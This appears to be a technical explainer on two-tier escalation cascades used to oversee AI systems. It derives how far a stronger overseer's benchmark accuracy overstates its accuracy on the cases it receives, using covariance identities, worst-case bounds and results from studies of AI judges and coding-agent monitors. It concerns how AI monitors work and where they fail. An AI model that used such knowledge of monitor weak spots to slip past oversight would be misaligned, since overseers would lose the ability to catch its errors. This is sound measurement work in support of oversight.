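# Measuring a stronger overseer's accuracy on the cases escalated to it

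## How escalation works and which accuracies it produces

Escalation is a way of checking the output of AI systems with two judges. The first, which is cheaper to run, looks at every case, settles the ones it is confident about and passes the rest to a more capable judge, which may be a larger AI model or a person. Whoever runs such a system needs to know how often its final verdicts are wrong, which depends partly on the second judge's accuracy on the cases it receives. That accuracy tends to be lower than its accuracy on a general test set, because the first judge passes on the cases it finds difficult, and these are often difficult for the second judge too.

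An overseer is the person or model that gives such verdicts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes oversight as monitoring an AI system in use, detecting risks or failures, and intervening when necessary. It lists decision thresholds and escalation procedures among the responsibilities of oversight staff. A verdict can settle a single narrow question, such as whether a chatbot's answer is correct or whether a coding agent (an AI system that runs commands on a computer by itself) may delete a directory. To score an overseer, one compares its verdicts with reference labels, the answers the scorer treats as correct.

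### Why oversight comes in tiers

Good judgement is scarce and expensive. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Tiers help with the scarcity of oversight in the first definition but do less for the second problem, since somebody at the top still has to judge the hardest cases correctly.

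There can be far more material to check than any team of people could review. IT Brief Australia, a trade publication, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had run an AI monitor for five months over tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents at work. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human security and safety teams, and many of those came from deliberate internal tests. Social media platforms have long used a similar arrangement, in which an algorithm filters the inappropriate content that is easy to detect and human moderators screen the rest. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) uses this arrangement as a motivating example.

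Cost matters even when both judges are models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) paired JEV with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reasons before it answers. JEV is a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label, but no text. JEV cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and took a median of 0.15 seconds per judgment, compared with about $12 and 1.9 seconds for GPT-6.

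Attention also matters when the overseer is a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks its user to approve commands and file changes, and users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic describes users who stop reading what they approve, though the 93% figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with an AI classifier's. If simpler rules haven't already allowed an action, a fast first stage gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block it, and a second stage reasons at length about the actions the first stage flagged. Auto mode has since become the default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

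### How a threshold splits the cases

The weaker overseer reviews every case, and the stronger overseer decides the cases that the weaker one escalates. These names describe positions in a pipeline, so the stronger overseer need not be better on every case, or even on average. In Claude Code's auto mode, both stages are the same model with different instructions.

A deferral rule determines which cases go to the stronger overseer. These are the escalated cases, and their share of all cases is the escalation rate, p. The stronger overseer never sees the other cases, called retained cases, and the weaker overseer's verdict on them stands. This arrangement is called a cascade.

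The most common deferral rule is a threshold on confidence. Suppose the weaker overseer is choosing the better of two answers and the threshold is 0.9. If it gives answer A a probability of 0.97, its verdict for A is final, but if it gives A only 0.62, the case goes to the stronger overseer. In the cascade that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-6 judged each escalated case without seeing JEV's output, and its verdict replaced JEV's. In a longer cascade, each model before the last escalates the cases where its confidence is below its own threshold, and the last model decides every case that reaches it.

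Raising the threshold escalates more cases and costs more. Whether the money is well spent depends on how well confidence tracks correctness. Li and colleagues tested a threshold of 0.9 on 1,610 pairs of answers that they had not used to set the threshold. It escalated 31.5% of the pairs, and those pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors. A deferral rule is meant to find the weaker overseer's mistakes, but a rule that does this well also creates the measurement problem, because the stronger overseer then receives an unusually difficult set of cases.

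Some pipelines escalate cases for reasons other than low confidence. In Claude Code's auto mode, the first stage flags actions that look dangerous and is instructed to err toward blocking, so the second stage receives those actions whether or not the first stage was unsure about them. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents check one another's medical reasoning and can call in a clinician. This system often requests human oversight when the agents' confidence is higher. We therefore can't assume that every deferral rule escalates the cases the weaker overseer was least sure of. The escalated cases still differ from the workload as a whole, and their difficulty should be measured.

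The theory began with selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces selective prediction to Chow's optimal confidence threshold of 1970 and to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 account of the trade-off between errors and the share of cases answered. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, where the model accounts for the strengths and weaknesses of whoever decides the cases it passes on. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied the idea of passing cases to a second judge to language models that grade other models' answers, with thresholds that guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people on the cases the cascade decides.

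### Four quantities and a formula

A cascade with two overseers has several accuracies that are easy to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is the stronger overseer's share of correct verdicts on a general set of cases that no deferral rule has selected. Accuracy on escalated cases is the same overseer's share of correct verdicts on the cases the pipeline sends to it. The accuracy gap is benchmark accuracy minus accuracy on escalated cases. Accuracy on retained cases is the weaker overseer's share of correct verdicts on the cases that are not escalated, where nobody reviews its verdicts. Composite error is the share of all cases, retained or escalated, on which the pipeline's final verdict is wrong.

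The last of these follows from the others. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, write the error of a two-model cascade as a sum of two probabilities: the probability that the first model keeps a case and gets it wrong, plus the probability that the first model defers and the second gets it wrong. Each of these is the share of cases that take that route multiplied by the error rate along it, which gives

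composite error = (1 − p) × (error on retained cases) + p × (error on escalated cases).

Mozannar and Sontag use the same sum as the loss for a classifier working with a human expert. The retained half also appears in selective prediction, where Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), call the share of cases a model answers its coverage (1 − p here) and its error rate on those cases its selective risk.

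The naive estimate uses this formula with benchmark error in place of error on escalated cases. On a single workload, it would be exactly right if the stronger overseer had the same chance of error on every case. A good deal of theory assumes this condition. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that when it holds, the best deferral rule is a threshold on the first model's true chance of being right. Madras and colleagues show that the older approach of applying a fixed penalty to each declined case is the special case of learning to defer in which the later decision-maker's loss is constant.

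This condition is strong, and Madras and colleagues give a medical example where it fails. A model that detects melanoma is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind and passes those cases to a doctor, who may be even worse at them. They advise evaluating the pipeline as a whole. There is similar evidence from judging AI text. GPT-6's accuracy falls where JEV's confidence falls, and in Jung and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed with one another less on the cases the cascade left undecided.

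### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. A workload of 1,000 cases has three bands of difficulty, and within each band the stronger overseer is as accurate on the cases it receives as it would be on the rest.

| Band | Cases | Stronger overseer right | Escalated | Retained | Weaker overseer right on retained cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 700 | 99% | 20 | 680 | 98% |
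| Medium | 200 | 90% | 80 | 120 | 85% |
| Hard | 100 | 60% | 80 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 93.3% | 180 | 820 | 94.7% |

If the stronger overseer judged every case, it would be right on 693 easy, 180 medium and 60 hard cases, or 933 in all, so its benchmark accuracy is 93.3%. On the 180 escalated cases, its expected number of correct verdicts is 19.8 + 72 + 48 = 139.8, or 77.7%. Its accuracy on each kind of case is unchanged, so the drop of 15.6 points comes entirely from the mix of cases. Hard cases make up 10% of the workload but 44% of what the weaker overseer escalates.

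The weaker overseer is right on 776.4 of the 820 cases it retains, so its error rate there is 5.3%. With p = 0.18,

composite error = 0.82 × 5.3% + 0.18 × 22.3% = 8.4%,

and composite accuracy is 91.6%. The naive estimate replaces 22.3% with the benchmark error of 6.7% and arrives at a composite error of 5.6%, or an accuracy of 94.4%.

The difference is only 2.8 points because just 18% of the cases are escalated. Even so, the pipeline makes about 84 wrong verdicts per 1,000 cases, 50% more than the 56 the naive estimate predicts.

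The naive estimate would also mislead an organisation choosing between this cascade and sending everything to the stronger overseer. The organisation would compare 94.4% for the cascade with 93.3% for the stronger overseer and conclude that the cascade is both cheaper and more accurate, when it is actually 1.7 points less accurate. The 94.4% would not look suspicious, because a cascade can be more accurate than its own stronger overseer. The one that Li and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on those 1,610 pairs, against 92.5% for GPT-6 alone. This happens when the weaker overseer is more accurate on the retained cases than the stronger one would have been. In the invented example, the weaker overseer is less accurate on those cases, at 94.7% against 96.7%.

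### When the benchmark comes from another workload

In the example, the benchmark was the workload itself, so the figure of 93.3% was correct for the 1,000 cases as a whole. It was wrong for the 180 escalated cases only because the deferral rule selected them. Published benchmark figures usually have the additional problem of being measured on different material.

That problem exists even without escalation. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 picked the preferred answer in 92.5% of pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. When asked to spot fabricated content in 200 general responses without a reference text, it agreed with the human labels 56.0% of the time, which is close to chance. Some of the drop may be due to the labels, which came from a different source, but the 92.5% still can't be used as an estimate of accuracy on the second task.

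The escalation rate changes with the workload too. Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.9 escalated 25% of the RewardBench pairs and 65% of the pairs from JudgeBench, where the verdict depends on objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and code. GPT-6's own accuracy was nearly the same on the two benchmarks, so it would not have revealed this difference. A shift within one benchmark can also do damage. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) set a cascade's threshold on 78 development items that turned out to be easier than the test items. The cascade then escalated only 16% of the test items and fell 17 points short. The paper concludes that setting a threshold takes a few hundred labelled items from the target workload.

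Selection by confidence usually makes the benchmark figure too high, while a change of workload can make it too high or too low. If the benchmark in the worked example had been deliberately difficult, with 10% easy, 40% medium and 50% hard cases, the stronger overseer would have scored 75.9% on it. That is slightly below the 77.7% it achieves on escalated cases, so the naive estimate would have slightly understated the pipeline's accuracy. Labelling a random sample of the organisation's own cases corrects only the workload error, and in the example the stronger overseer would still score 93.3% on that sample. Correcting the selection error as well requires scoring it on the cases that the weaker overseer escalates, which gives 77.7%.

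## Why the benchmark figure overstates accuracy, and by how much

When the benchmark comes from the workload itself, the naive estimate is wrong only if the stronger overseer's accuracy on the cases it receives differs from its accuracy on the rest. A covariance measures this difference and gives the exact size of the error, for any overseers and any deferral rule.

### The error as a covariance

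For each case, let G = 1 if the weaker overseer escalates it and 0 if not. Let S = 1 if the stronger overseer would judge the case correctly and 0 if it would not, including cases it never sees. Write E[ ] for an average over all cases, so that E[G] is the escalation rate p and E[S] is the benchmark accuracy. The covariance of S and G is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

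Cov(S, G) = E[SG] − E[S] × p.

It is negative when the stronger overseer tends to be wrong on the cases that the weaker one escalates. E[SG] is the share of all cases that take the escalation route and end in a correct verdict. Dividing it by p gives the accuracy on escalated cases:

accuracy on escalated cases = E[SG] / p = E[S] + Cov(S, G) / p.

The accuracy gap is therefore −Cov(S, G) / p. The error in the naive estimate comes only from the escalated cases, which are a share p of the workload, so the estimate overstates composite accuracy by p times the gap, or −Cov(S, G).

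In the three-band example, E[SG] is 0.1398 and E[S] × p is 0.933 × 0.18 = 0.1679, so the covariance is −0.0281. Its magnitude is the 2.8 points by which the naive estimate overstated composite accuracy, and dividing that by 0.18 gives the gap of 15.6 points.

Each band's contribution to the covariance is its share of the workload, times the difference between its accuracy and 93.3%, times the difference between its escalation rate and 18%. Hard cases account for 2.1 points of the 2.8-point error and easy cases for 0.6. Medium cases contribute only about 0.1 points, although the weaker overseer escalates just as many of them as hard ones, because the stronger overseer's 90% accuracy on them is close to its average. These contributions add up to the whole error only because the example assumes that the stronger overseer is equally accurate on escalated and retained cases within a band. If the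 weaker overseer escalated the most difficult cases in the hard band, the error would be larger, and scoring the benchmark band by band wouldn't reveal the increase.

If a coin toss decides which cases to escalate, G is independent of S, so E[SG] equals E[S] × p and the covariance is zero. The stronger overseer's accuracy on escalated cases then equals its benchmark accuracy, apart from sampling noise. On 180 cases drawn at random from the example, its score would seldom differ from 93.3% by more than about 4 points, so a score of 77.7% on 180 escalated cases would be clear evidence of selection.

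### The worst case that a benchmark allows

A benchmark figure doesn't reveal the covariance, but it does limit it. Suppose the stronger overseer is wrong on a share e of the whole workload. The escalated cases it gets wrong can't make up more than e of all cases, since that is all the errors it makes, or more than p, since that is all the cases it receives. Its error rate on escalated cases is therefore at most e/p, or 100% if e is larger than p. This gives

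lowest possible accuracy on escalated cases = max(0, 1 − e/p).

The table applies this to a stronger overseer with 95% benchmark accuracy. The last column is p times the largest possible gap.

| Escalation rate | Lowest possible accuracy on escalated cases | Largest gap | Largest overstatement of composite accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0% | 95 points | 0.95 points |
| 5% | 0% | 95 points | 4.75 points |
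| 10% | 50% | 45 points | 4.5 points |
| 20% | 75% | 20 points | 4.0 points |
| 50% | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 points |

An overseer with 95% benchmark accuracy could therefore be wrong on every case it receives if the escalation rate is 5%. If the rate is 20%, the overseer must be right on at least 75% of the cases it receives. The bound is weakest for pipelines that escalate a very small share of cases. OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents sent so few records to human reviewers that almost any benchmark error rate would exceed the escalation rate, so benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy on the records they received.

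The overstatement is more limited for the composite figure, where it can never exceed e. But the composite error of a good pipeline may be about the same size as e, so the overstatement can still be large relative to the error. In the three-band example, e is 6.7% and the largest possible overstatement is 5.5 points, so a naive composite error of 5.6% could correspond to a true error as high as 11.1%. The actual overstatement is 2.8 points, about half the maximum.

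All of this assumes the benchmark figure is exact. The figure could also understate the overseer's accuracy on escalated cases, since at any of the escalation rates in the table, an overseer with the same benchmark score could be right on every case it receives.

### Shared difficulty and private weakness

Where a pipeline falls within these limits depends on why the weaker overseer lacks confidence. For example, two first-stage reviewers of chatbot answers might each escalate 18% of cases and be equally good at flagging their own mistakes. The first has low confidence when the question is vague or the evidence conflicts, and the second when the answer is in Portuguese, which it reads badly. The stronger overseer reads Portuguese well, so it does about as well on the second reviewer's escalations as on anything else. But vague questions and conflicting evidence are harder for it too, so its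 accuracy on the first reviewer's escalations falls below its benchmark. Neither the benchmark nor the reviewers' records of catching their own mistakes would show this difference in accuracy.

Real judges can share a great deal of difficulty. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with Perplexity's Decider, which, like JEV, returns probabilities and no text. One of their tests used ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English that human raters had scored on ordered levels. Gemini matched the raters' level on 52.8% of the judgments that the Decider got right, but on only 9.4% of those it got wrong. If a perfect deferral rule had sent Gemini exactly the Decider's mistakes, Gemini's accuracy on escalated cases would have been 9.4%, against 29.8% on all the essays. (Both figures are low partly because nearly half the human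 labels depend on how one rounds a half-level.)

No such rule was available, because the Decider's confidence on these essays was almost unrelated to whether it was right. A confidence threshold would have escalated its mistakes at nearly the same rate as its correct decisions, so the gap between the stronger overseer's benchmark accuracy and its accuracy on escalated cases would probably have been small. Shared errors produce a gap only to the extent that the deferral rule escalates them, so improving the rule tends to widen the gap when the two overseers fail on the same cases.

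### What selection gains and what it gives back

A cascade's accuracy depends on two covariances, one for each overseer. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, prove the relation for cascades of two language models. In the terms used here, their theorem is

composite error = (1 − p) × (weaker overseer's overall error) + p × (stronger overseer's overall error) + Cov(G, stronger overseer's error) − Cov(G, weaker overseer's error).

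The proof starts from the composite error, which is the average of (1 − G) × (weaker overseer's error) + G × (stronger overseer's error), where each error is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Replacing the average of each product with the product of the averages plus a covariance gives the result. The first two terms are the error that random escalation would produce at the same rate. The third is the error added by sending the stronger overseer cases that it finds hard. Since the stronger overseer's error is 1 − S, this term equals −Cov(S, G), the amount by which the naive estimate is wrong. The last term is the reduction in error from escalating the weaker overseer's mistakes.

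Applying the theorem to the three-band example also requires assuming that, in each band, the weaker overseer would have been as accurate on the escalated cases as it was on the retained ones. Its overall error is then 10.4%, and random escalation at 18% would give a composite error of 9.7%. Choosing cases by confidence catches more of the weaker overseer's mistakes, which lowers the composite error by 4.2 points, but the stronger overseer also has difficulty with those cases, which raises it by 2.8 points and gives the 8.4% found earlier. Two thirds of the benefit of choosing cases by confidence is therefore lost, but the naive estimate includes all of it.

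Zellinger and Thomson argue that the stronger model's covariance is much smaller than the weaker model's in practice, and they use only the weaker model's to predict how well a cascade will do. They tested three models as the first stage before Qwen3 235B-A22B on the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate alone than Llama 3.3 70B but made the best first stage, because its estimates of its own correctness tracked its mistakes best. This result supports using the weaker model's covariance to choose a first stage, but it doesn't support leaving out the stronger model's covariance when estimating composite accuracy, because all of the error in that estimate comes from the omitted covariance, even when it is small.

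The overstatement is not always small. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested a cascade on 1,218 prompts, with a small specialised model as the first stage and the larger Gemma 4 31B-it as the second. On the full set, the small model alone was right on 92.7% of prompts and Gemma alone on 87.5%. When the cascade escalated the half on which the small model was least confident, its overall accuracy was 87.7%. Escalating a random half would be expected to give 90.1%, so choosing by confidence lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

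In the theorem's terms, Gemma's covariance exceeded the small model's by 2.4 points. If the small model was at least as accurate on its confident half as it was overall, Gemma was right on at most 82.7% of the prompts it received. The benchmark figure would then overstate Gemma's accuracy on those prompts by almost 5 points, and possibly by as much as 12. Gemma also did 10 points worse on them than the small model would have done. At an escalation rate of 10%, the cascade was right on 93.4% of prompts, slightly above the small model alone, though the paper claims no difference between the two.

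### Separating two kinds of discrimination

The usual measure of a confidence score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen case with a wrong one. A score with an AUROC of 0.5 separates right from wrong no better than chance, and a score with an AUROC of 1 separates them perfectly. People normally compute the AUROC using the verdicts of the overseer that produced the score. They can also compute it using the stronger overseer's verdicts, which measures how well the weaker overseer's confidence separates the cases the stronger one gets right from those it gets wrong. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) showed that the value of a cascade depends on both AUROCs.

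Line up all the cases by the weaker overseer's confidence, lowest first, and give each a position R between 0 and 1. Escalating a share t of the cases means escalating those with R below t. If t runs evenly from 0 to 1, a case at position R is escalated for a share 1 − R of the possible rates. The average of Cov(S, G) over all escalation rates is therefore Cov(S, 1 − R), or −Cov(S, R). For a variable that is either 0 or 1, such a covariance depends on how far apart the two groups lie. If the stronger overseer's accuracy is a, then

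Cov(S, R) = a(1 − a) × (average position of cases it gets right − average position of cases it gets wrong).

The difference in average position works out to the AUROC minus one half. The same calculation applies to the weaker overseer, whose accuracy we can call b. For a cascade with two overseers, Bouchard's identity is then

average gain over random escalation = b(1 − b)(AUROC for the weaker − ½) − a(1 − a)(AUROC for the stronger − ½).

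The term subtracted on the right is also the amount by which the naive estimate overstates composite accuracy, averaged over all escalation rates. If the stronger overseer's accuracy is 83% and the AUROC is 0.65, the average overstatement is 2.1 percentage points.

Two pipelines whose weaker overseers are equally good at spotting their own errors can differ in how much they gain from escalation and in how far the benchmark figure overstates accuracy. Suppose the weaker overseer is 80% accurate, its confidence predicts its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.9, and the stronger overseer is 90% accurate. If the weaker overseer's confidence predicts the stronger overseer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.6, the average gain over random escalation is 5.5 points and the average overstatement is 0.9. If that second AUROC is 0.9, the gain falls to 2.8 points and the overstatement rises to 3.6.

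Bouchard tested this by simulation. He kept the recorded correctness and costs of eight language models' answers on five question-answering benchmarks, but replaced the models' confidence scores with artificial ones. In one version, each model's score reflected only whether that model had answered correctly, plus noise. In others, the score also partly reflected the question's difficulty, measured as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. He adjusted the noise to keep each score's AUROC for its own model at 0.9, then searched for the best cascades of up to three models at many budgets. The table compares the score based only on the model's own correctness with the one that relied on shared difficulty as heavily as the target AUROC allowed. The later answer is the one the rest of the cascade would return.

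| Benchmark | AUROC for the later answer: own correctness | AUROC for the later answer: shared difficulty | Gain over random: own correctness | Gain over random: shared difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.68 | 0.89 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.91 | 5.7 points | 2.0 points |
| MATH | 0.67 | 0.93 | 3.9 points | −1.1 points |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.79 | 3.2 points | −1.8 points |
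| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 | 0.89 | 5.3 points | −0.1 points |

A score built from the first model's own correctness also predicts the stronger overseer's correctness with an AUROC above 0.5, because models tend to fail on the same questions. So even a first model that detects only its own mistakes will escalate cases that are harder than average for the overseer.

The factors b(1 − b) and a(1 − a) explain why the gains are negative even for scores that find their own model's errors so well. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the cheapest model was right on 4.4% and the best on 38.2%, so the second factor is more than five times the first. When the first model is almost always wrong, nearly every question would benefit from a better model, and a limited escalation budget is best used on questions that the better model can answer. Escalating the least confident cases first uses the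 budget on questions that neither model can answer.

Shared difficulty also removed the benefit of a third model. When each model's scores were based on its own correctness, allowing a third model added between 0.44 and 1.07 points on four of the benchmarks. With the heaviest shared difficulty, the change was slightly negative on all four. Two-model cascades still beat the best single model within budget, but by a smaller margin. These comparisons use one random draw of scores, and the search could choose different models under each kind of score, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

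Real confidence scores fall between the two extremes. Bouchard examined seven of them, five computed from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words and two trained to predict correctness. In two-model cascades, they predicted the first model's correctness with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.80, and the later model's with an AUROC between about 0.56 and 0.73. On every benchmark, then, the later model was less accurate where the first was less confident. The two values were closest on MATH, where one trained score reached 0.75 for the first model and 0.73 for the later one. Escalating by that score gained an average of only 0.3 points over escalating at random. These models answered questions rather than judging other systems' work, but the identity applies to both tasks.

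### Which cases ought to go up

The best deferral rule takes account of both overseers. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that accuracy, less a fixed charge c for each escalation, is highest when a pipeline escalates a case exactly if

(chance that the stronger overseer is right on it) − (chance that the weaker overseer is right on it) > c.

The loss from a wrong routing decision is the distance between that difference and c, so it is small for borderline cases. A confidence threshold uses only the weaker overseer's chance of being right, but it still does as well as the best rule if sorting cases by that chance gives the same order as sorting them by the difference.

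The three-band example meets this condition, because the stronger overseer's advantage is 1 point on easy cases, 5 on medium ones and 20 on hard ones. With a charge of 3 points, the best rule escalates all 300 medium and hard cases and no easy ones. Composite accuracy rises from 91.6% to 92.6%. But the stronger overseer is right on 80% of the cases it receives, and the naive estimate is now 96.6%, which is 4.0 points too high instead of 2.8. A large accuracy gap therefore doesn't show that a deferral rule is bad, because the best rule escalates the cases where the stronger overseer helps most, even if it is often wrong on them.

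Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three conditions under which a confidence threshold performs worse than the best rule, and tested each on image classifiers. They compared the threshold with learned rules, in which a small network uses only the first model's output to estimate how much the second model would help.

The first condition is that the second model is a specialist. The first model had learned all the categories in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, while the second had learned every dog category but had seen only a small fraction of the other images. A confidence threshold sent the second model non-dog images that it classified poorly. The learned rules identified the dog images and did better, particularly at low escalation rates. When the second model had trained on all the images, the threshold was highly competitive with the learned rules.

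Label noise is another. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 categories of a different collection, CIFAR-100. Neither model could learn those categories, so the first model had low confidence on their images, and a confidence threshold escalated them to the second model, which did no better. The learned rules could avoid escalating those images and leave the escalations for cases where the second model helped.

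Finally, the cases may change between training and use. Here the models trained on many images of some categories and few of others, then faced all categories equally often. The larger model coped better with the rare categories, and a learned rule could send those images to it. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) found that corrupted images can break a cascade in two ways. Severe noise on CIFAR-100 images pushed both models below 10% accuracy, so escalating no longer helped. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the large model stayed substantially more accurate than the small one, but the small model became worse at choosing which cases to escalate. A benchmark on clean images would badly overstate the large model's accuracy in the first situation. In the second, the more serious problem would be among the cases the small model kept.

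Learned rules also have problems. In one specialist test by Jitkrittum and colleagues, a learned rule fitted its training images well but did not carry over to new ones. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) ran a variant of their experiments and found that a rule that estimates the second model's confidence did significantly worse on corrupted data than the paper's newer method. On the evidence-inference prompts, by contrast, a learned rule and a plain threshold differed by less than half a point at every escalation rate, and neither had a detectable advantage.

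### When the gap vanishes or reverses

The gap disappears if escalation is random, or if the weaker overseer's low confidence comes entirely from a weakness the stronger one doesn't share, as with the Portuguese answers. It also shrinks as the escalation rate approaches 100%, because the escalated cases become nearly the whole workload.

The benchmark figure understates accuracy on escalated cases when the covariance between escalation and the stronger overseer's correctness is positive. Suppose a workload has 1,000 legal questions, of which 100 concern tax, and the stronger overseer is a tax lawyer who is right on 95% of the tax questions and 70% of the others. Her benchmark accuracy is 72.5%. If the deferral rule sends her only the tax questions, her accuracy on escalated cases is 95%, and the naive estimate, which uses her benchmark figure, understates composite accuracy by 2.25 points.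 If the weaker overseer is confident about tax and instead sends her 100 typical questions on other subjects, her accuracy on them is 70%, which is below her benchmark. Her skills are the same in both pipelines, so knowing that she is a specialist isn't enough to tell whether the benchmark figure is too high or too low.

A deferral rule can also narrow the gap by not escalating the hard cases. In the three-band example, if the rule escalated only the 200 medium cases, the stronger overseer would be 90% accurate on the cases it received, close to its benchmark of 93.3%. The naive estimate of composite accuracy would then be only 0.7 points too high. But the weaker overseer would now decide all 100 hard cases and get 60 of them wrong, where the stronger one would have got 40 wrong. Composite accuracy would be 90.6%, lower than under either of the other two rules, even though the stronger overseer's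 accuracy on escalated cases would be higher than under both.

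## Experiments in which two AI judges label every case

Measuring the accuracy gap requires knowing how often the stronger overseer is right on the cases it receives and how often it would have been right on the rest. A pipeline in use provides only the first figure, because the stronger overseer never sees the cases that aren't escalated. When both overseers are AI models, researchers can get the second figure too, since a few thousand extra verdicts cost little. In a method called offline replay, they run both judges on every item of a labelled benchmark, record the verdicts and the weaker judge's confidence, and work out which verdict would have stood under a given confidence threshold.

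When both judges label every case, both accuracies come from the same items, instructions and reference labels, so a change of workload can't explain a difference between them. The researcher can also try any escalation threshold without running the judges again, and can check whether the stronger judge would have done better on the cases it was never sent.

### JEV and GPT-6 on 4,850 items

The largest such experiment on AI judges, by Li and colleagues, pairs JEV with GPT-6. It used 1,500 pairs of answers from RewardBench, 350 from JudgeBench, and 3,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark in which the judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports a short answer. Half of the HaluEval answers are correct and half are fabricated. JEV judged every pair in both orders, and its confidence is the average over the two. GPT-6 judged pairs in one order only. With a threshold of 0.9, the results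 were as follows.

| | Cases | JEV right | GPT-6 right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retained | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Escalated | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| All | 4,850 | 88.6% | 90.0% |

GPT-6 is 90.0% accurate on the benchmark and 75.0% accurate on escalated cases, an accuracy gap of 15 points. Sampling error on 1,106 cases is less than 3 points either way, far too small to explain the gap.

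The cascade as a whole was right on 90.2% of the items. The naive estimate, based on the assumption that GPT-6 is right on 90.0% of the escalated cases, is 93.6%. Both figures include the 198 mistakes JEV made on the cases it retained. The naive estimate includes only about 110 mistakes by GPT-6, but GPT-6 actually made about 276, so more than half of the cascade's errors were on escalated cases.

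The size of the gap depends on the threshold. Li and colleagues also report both judges' accuracy on cases where JEV's confidence was below 0.6 and on cases where it was exactly 1, which is enough to calculate two more rows.

| JEV's confidence on escalated cases | Escalation rate | GPT-6 right on them | Accuracy gap | Overstatement of composite accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.6 | 4.4% | 69.6% | 20 points | 0.9 points |
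| Below 0.9 | 22.8% | 75.0% | 15 points | 3.4 points |
| Below 1 | 51.9% | 83% | 7 points | 3.7 points |

A pipeline that escalates very few cases has the largest gap but the smallest error in its composite figure. The gap is the relevant measure for deciding how far to trust a verdict on an escalated case, so the benchmark figure is least accurate for that purpose when the pipeline is most selective.

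In the first row, JEV was wrong on 96 of the 214 cases, and GPT-6 was right on 63 of those 96. But GPT-6 was wrong on about 32 of the 118 cases that JEV got right. Replacing JEV's verdicts with GPT-6's on all 214 cases would therefore add a net 31 correct verdicts, about half the number of corrections.

GPT-5.6 Sol, like GPT-6, was less accurate on the cases escalated to it. Li and colleagues also simulated a cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6 Sol, a cheaper model that scored 91.1% on these items, slightly higher than GPT-6. The cascade scored 91.2%. Subtracting JEV's correct verdicts on the cases it kept implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was right on about 79% of the escalated cases, 12 points below its score on all the items.

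### The gap on each benchmark

Li and colleagues report GPT-6's accuracy on escalated cases only for the three benchmarks combined, but it can be calculated for each one from their other figures. On RewardBench, JEV retained 1,130 pairs and was wrong on 20, so it was right on 1,110. The cascade was right on 93.8% of all 1,500 pairs, or 1,407, so GPT-6 must have been right on 297 of the 370 pairs escalated to it. The same calculation gives 207 of 227 on JudgeBench and about 326 of 509 on HaluEval. Together these make 830 correct verdicts on 1,106 cases, which matches the pooled accuracy of 75.0%.

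| Benchmark | Escalated | JEV right on escalated | GPT-6 right on escalated | GPT-6 right on all | Accuracy gap | Overstatement of composite accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeBench | 65% | 74% | 91% | 93.1% | 2 points | 1.3 points |
| RewardBench | 25% | 77% | 80% | 92.5% | 12 points | 3.0 points |
| HaluEval | 17% | 59% | 64% | 88.4% | 24 points | 4.1 points |

On JudgeBench the gap nearly disappears. A judge there often has to work out the answer before it can say which response is right, and only GPT-6 reasons before giving a verdict. Across all the benchmarks in the study, JEV was right on 68.4% of logic puzzles and GPT-6 on 95.9%, and JEV trailed by 13 points on code and 14 on mathematics. When JEV lacks confidence because it can't work out the answer, it passes the case to a judge that usually can, as in the invented case of the Portuguese answers. GPT-6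 was right on 60 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that JEV got wrong when judging them in a single order.

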